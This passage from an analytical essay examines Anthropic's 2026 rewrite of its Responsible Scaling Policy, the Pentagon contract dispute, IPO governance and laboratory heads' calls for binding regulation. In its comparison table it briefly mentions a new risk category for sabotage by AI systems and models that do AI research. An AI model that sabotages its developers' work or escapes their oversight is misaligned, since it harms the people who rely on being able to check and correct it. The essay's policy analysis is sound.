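Anthropic published the first version of its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy originally consisted of if-then promises. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would apply stricter protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

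A complete rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei. The table draws on the 2026 policy and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organization.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | Dropped as a general promise |
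| Security against theft by governments | Required at a later safety level | Weakened to a recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A model able to replace an entry-level researcher triggered a written case that Anthropic had made the risks acceptable | Weakened: a higher threshold, and the written case is a recommendation |
| Planning ahead | Safeguards for two levels beyond current models | Weakened to the next level only |
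| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Dropped without explanation |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | Added |
| Reports on risk | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Added: an overall Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only Anthropic uses |
| Public safety goals | None | Added: a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is not binding |
| Better safeguards at a rival | No promise | Added: a significant effort to match them if the cost is comparable |

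Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors do. These safeguards include software that blocks requests about biological weapons.

It also still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Anthropic's definition of "highly capable" is demanding, since the model must be able to fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

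These promises do not commit Anthropic to wait in a close race where at least one capable rival is careless. A laboratory under competitive pressure is most likely to cut corners in such a race.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but the tests did not show the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because stronger models had come out by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. The research organization RAND had described its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

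All three stemmed from a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

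The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that an AI model had crossed a threshold, because an admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The hidden-task model would predict this, because outsiders could see whether Anthropic declared a threshold crossed, but only the company could see how close its AI model was to crossing it.

Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning, and their view of the rewrite improved as they studied it. But they think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning to governments. They think governments will not react the same way to a report that calls the risk too high while justifying the release.

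Williams and Freund also describe a loss of trust. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency". In the second version, Anthropic broadened the clause to let itself lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. Many people still thought the pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable to the new reports.

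The Klein and Leffler condition helps explain the disagreement. Anthropic was in effect admitting that it would not keep its most expensive promise, because *g* was the cost of losing the race. A promise the company expects to break is worth little, and withdrawing it is more honest. But the public pledge had increased the penalty for a breach by making one easy to recognize, and withdrawing the pledge removed that penalty.

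Anthropic could have kept more of the penalty by moving the escape clause into the main text and promising to announce publicly whenever it used it. Version 3.0 partly does this. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks, the board and an independent trust must approve the Risk Report, and the company must describe its rivals' safeguards and its own efforts to get the risk regulated. Williams and Freund suggest other promises Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

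The new reports are a sensible answer to the hidden-task problem because they make more of the hidden work visible. Regular staff also receive them unredacted. However, Anthropic mostly evaluates itself. It must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide whether a report meets those conditions.

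### Did the Pentagon dispute cause the rewrite?

The payoff cannot have caused the policy rewrite, which took effect two days before Amodei's refusal and four days before Claude reached the top of the App Store. The dispute itself probably didn't influence the rewrite either, although the two sides had been negotiating since the fall. Anthropic's stated reasons for the rewrite do not mention the Pentagon, and the policy covers catastrophic risks, while the two red lines were in the usage policy and the contract.

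Anthropic had also been loosening its safety commitments long before February. It broadened the escape clause in October 2024. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. Dated drafts and board minutes would show whether the dispute affected the final text or its release date.

Still, the same week illustrates what Holmström and Milgrom feared. Many people who downloaded Claude that weekend to reward the company for keeping its word probably did not know that it had just withdrawn a promise that matters more to most AI safety researchers.

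Any effect of the payoff on hidden commitments should appear later. Anthropic made three more revisions by late May and a fourth, version 3.4, on July 8. Researchers could list every promise in each version, mark the ones customers are likely to hear about, and compare the changes with those at the 11 other companies. If Anthropic's obscure promises weakened faster after February than the other companies' did, while its well-known promises did not weaken, that would give the hidden-task model some support.

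### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's Amodei argued in a September essay that companies can pursue commercial success while competing on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to the company's brand, but advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow its releases or limit what it earns from its best models.

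The prospectus is more cautious than the essay. In it, Anthropic warned that safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth. As an example, it said it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its defenses against theft.

This is useful evidence because the delay was expensive and nobody outside the company was likely to notice it at the time. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, or about 13% a month. As a rough estimate, if a month's delay set back all of the company's growth by a month, revenue in such a quarter would be about 12%, or $2 billion, lower. The true cost was surely smaller, since existing models kept selling. But consumer subscriptions gained from the Pentagon dispute were worth at most about $160 million in a year, so consumer goodwill alone could not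 pay for many delays like this.

Anthropic also had a selfish reason to wait, because a thief who copied the model would take its most valuable property. The delay therefore shows that the company will give up time for security, but not that it would do the same for a safeguard that mainly protects other people.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wanted to sound normal to investors. He also thinks it makes clear that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants other measures to apply across the industry. This position matches the February policy and a June report on AI that builds AI. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes that report as offering a pause only if frontier competitors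 verifiably paused too.

The word "verifiably" is reasonable, because a laboratory that stopped while a rival secretly continued would lose its position for nothing. But the promise doesn't bind the company until someone builds a system for checking whether rivals have stopped. A company that wants to be believed can help build that system before it is needed, for example by publishing what evidence it would accept from a rival.

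### What public shareholders change

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and the shares closed the first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The warnings about safety costs evidently did not deter buyers, though buyers may have expected those costs to be small.

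The new shareholders have little power to make Anthropic abandon its promises. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who controls the company:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.
- A company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.
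- Employees receive a special class of shares that votes only on certain limited matters.
- Holders of ordinary Class A shares have one vote each. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares with no vote.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Together, these rules should help the company plan further ahead, because an impatient fund can sell its shares but cannot vote out the management.

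Under the same rules, outsiders have little power to make Anthropic keep a promise. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over how directors balance competing interests, but not the people the public benefit is meant to serve. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Mowshowitz notes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them, and he thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Much therefore depends on the seven founders, whose wealth rises with the share price.

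Shareholders have indirect influence too. Anthropic pays staff partly in shares and may need to raise more money, so a falling share price would hurt even executives whom shareholders cannot outvote. Shareholders can sue if the company misleads them. This makes false statements about safety riskier than when Anthropic was private, but it also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. Anthropic has warned that its own public comments on AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*).

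Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to shareholders but omits the risks to everyone else. He adds that Anthropic's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort rather than results. Effort is easier for a company to display, so the hidden-task problem appears even in the one document meant to measure the company's effect on the public. He proposes a separate statement of risks to the public, which could, for example, report who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the authority to overrule it.

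### How rivals and the Pentagon responded

Most of the terms that OpenAI, Google and the Pentagon's other AI suppliers accepted for classified networks are secret. But Hegseth's January instruction requires an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the other suppliers probably accepted one like OpenAI's.

Anthropic was negotiating over its own contract, but because of that instruction, a company that now wants the same two limits has to ask for an exception to a standing rule. Unless the full D.C. Circuit reverses the September ruling, good motives will not protect that company from being designated a supply chain risk.

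There is no public record of another leading laboratory refusing the clause since February. The punishment may have deterred other laboratories, but that is hard to prove because they may never have intended to refuse. Google, for example, had already stopped ruling out weapons work.

The public response influenced one rival, OpenAI, which strengthened its surveillance clause after the protests. The payoff seems to have encouraged companies to sign but ask for better wording, which is much safer for them than refusing.

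A second refusal would also bring in fewer customers than the first. If Google had refused in March, users who wanted a chatbot from a company that had stood up to the Pentagon would already have had one. Google's expected punishment would not have fallen as much unless many companies had refused together. Each company therefore has little reason to go second and would prefer that others join a refusal before it does.

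Both forces may be weaker than they look. By the rough account of Anthropic's first year, the dispute cost or gained the company no more than about 2% of its annualized revenue. A lab that studied the figures rather than the headlines might conclude that it could afford to follow its own judgment. But it would also have seen Commerce shut down Anthropic's best models in June, and it could not rule out a connection to the February dispute.

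### When conflict itself becomes attractive

A laboratory could also learn from Anthropic's experience that fighting the government is good publicity, whatever the fight is about. This would be dangerous because the officials who overreach also have legitimate work to do, such as testing models before release, warning companies about security flaws, and sometimes asking for a delay. Cooperation with this work mostly happens in private and wins no customers, so in Holmström and Milgrom's terms it is a hidden task, while denouncing an inspector is a visible one.

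Officials who expect a company to publicize every request may also tell it less about the threats they know of, or act first and explain later, as Commerce arguably did in June. A company that already distrusts officials will take this as proof of bad faith, and the next request will go worse.

Anthropic does not seem to have come to see conflict in general as an asset. It resisted withdrawing Fable voluntarily in June, but then obeyed the order and agreed to cooperate more closely with the government. Its prospectus describes the Pentagon dispute as a danger to its business.

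Before a dispute becomes public, directors can guard against the problem by asking what terms the company would accept. In February, Anthropic would have accepted a contract with two limits or an orderly transfer to another supplier. A company that cannot name acceptable terms may want the dispute more than a resolution. Directors can also avoid tying the pay of executives or their public relations staff to attention and sign-ups during a dispute, which is a direct application of Holmström and Milgrom's flat wage.

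### Laboratory heads call for binding rules

If no laboratory will slow down alone, the obvious remedy is a law that binds all of them. Such a law would reduce *g*, because a company that kept its promise would no longer fall behind. Inspectors would increase *d*. Williams and Freund argued in March that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

In September, Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei then proposed legislation for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. It would also let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

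Endorsing a slowdown requires almost no sacrifice until someone writes a law, and the four men's companies have different records on regulation. OpenAI agreed to sign the EU's code of practice, while Musk's xAI sued three states over their AI laws. Anthropic has offered the most detail. Amodei's November proposal sounds stronger than the draft bill Anthropic circulated privately, and the company's next draft will show whether its position has changed.

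Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules or regulators that serve the industry they are supposed to control. The charge is plausible because large laboratories can easily afford assessments and resident evaluators that would burden a newcomer, and a slower race would help today's leaders keep their customers. Anthropic has said that regulation should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, but that would not help a well-funded company trying to catch up.

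On the other hand, the proposed waiting period would mainly bind the leading company, since only it has a much stronger model to hold back. A follower could use those two or three months to catch up. If a company only wanted protection from competitors, it would also be odd for it to propose giving the power to block training to an administration that has punished it twice.

A rule looks like regulatory capture if it requires things the large laboratories already do, overrides stricter state laws and leaves enforcement to people the companies choose. It looks like a genuine limit if it would have stopped or delayed one of its sponsor's recent releases. Legislators could ask each chief executive to name such a release and estimate what the delay would have cost.
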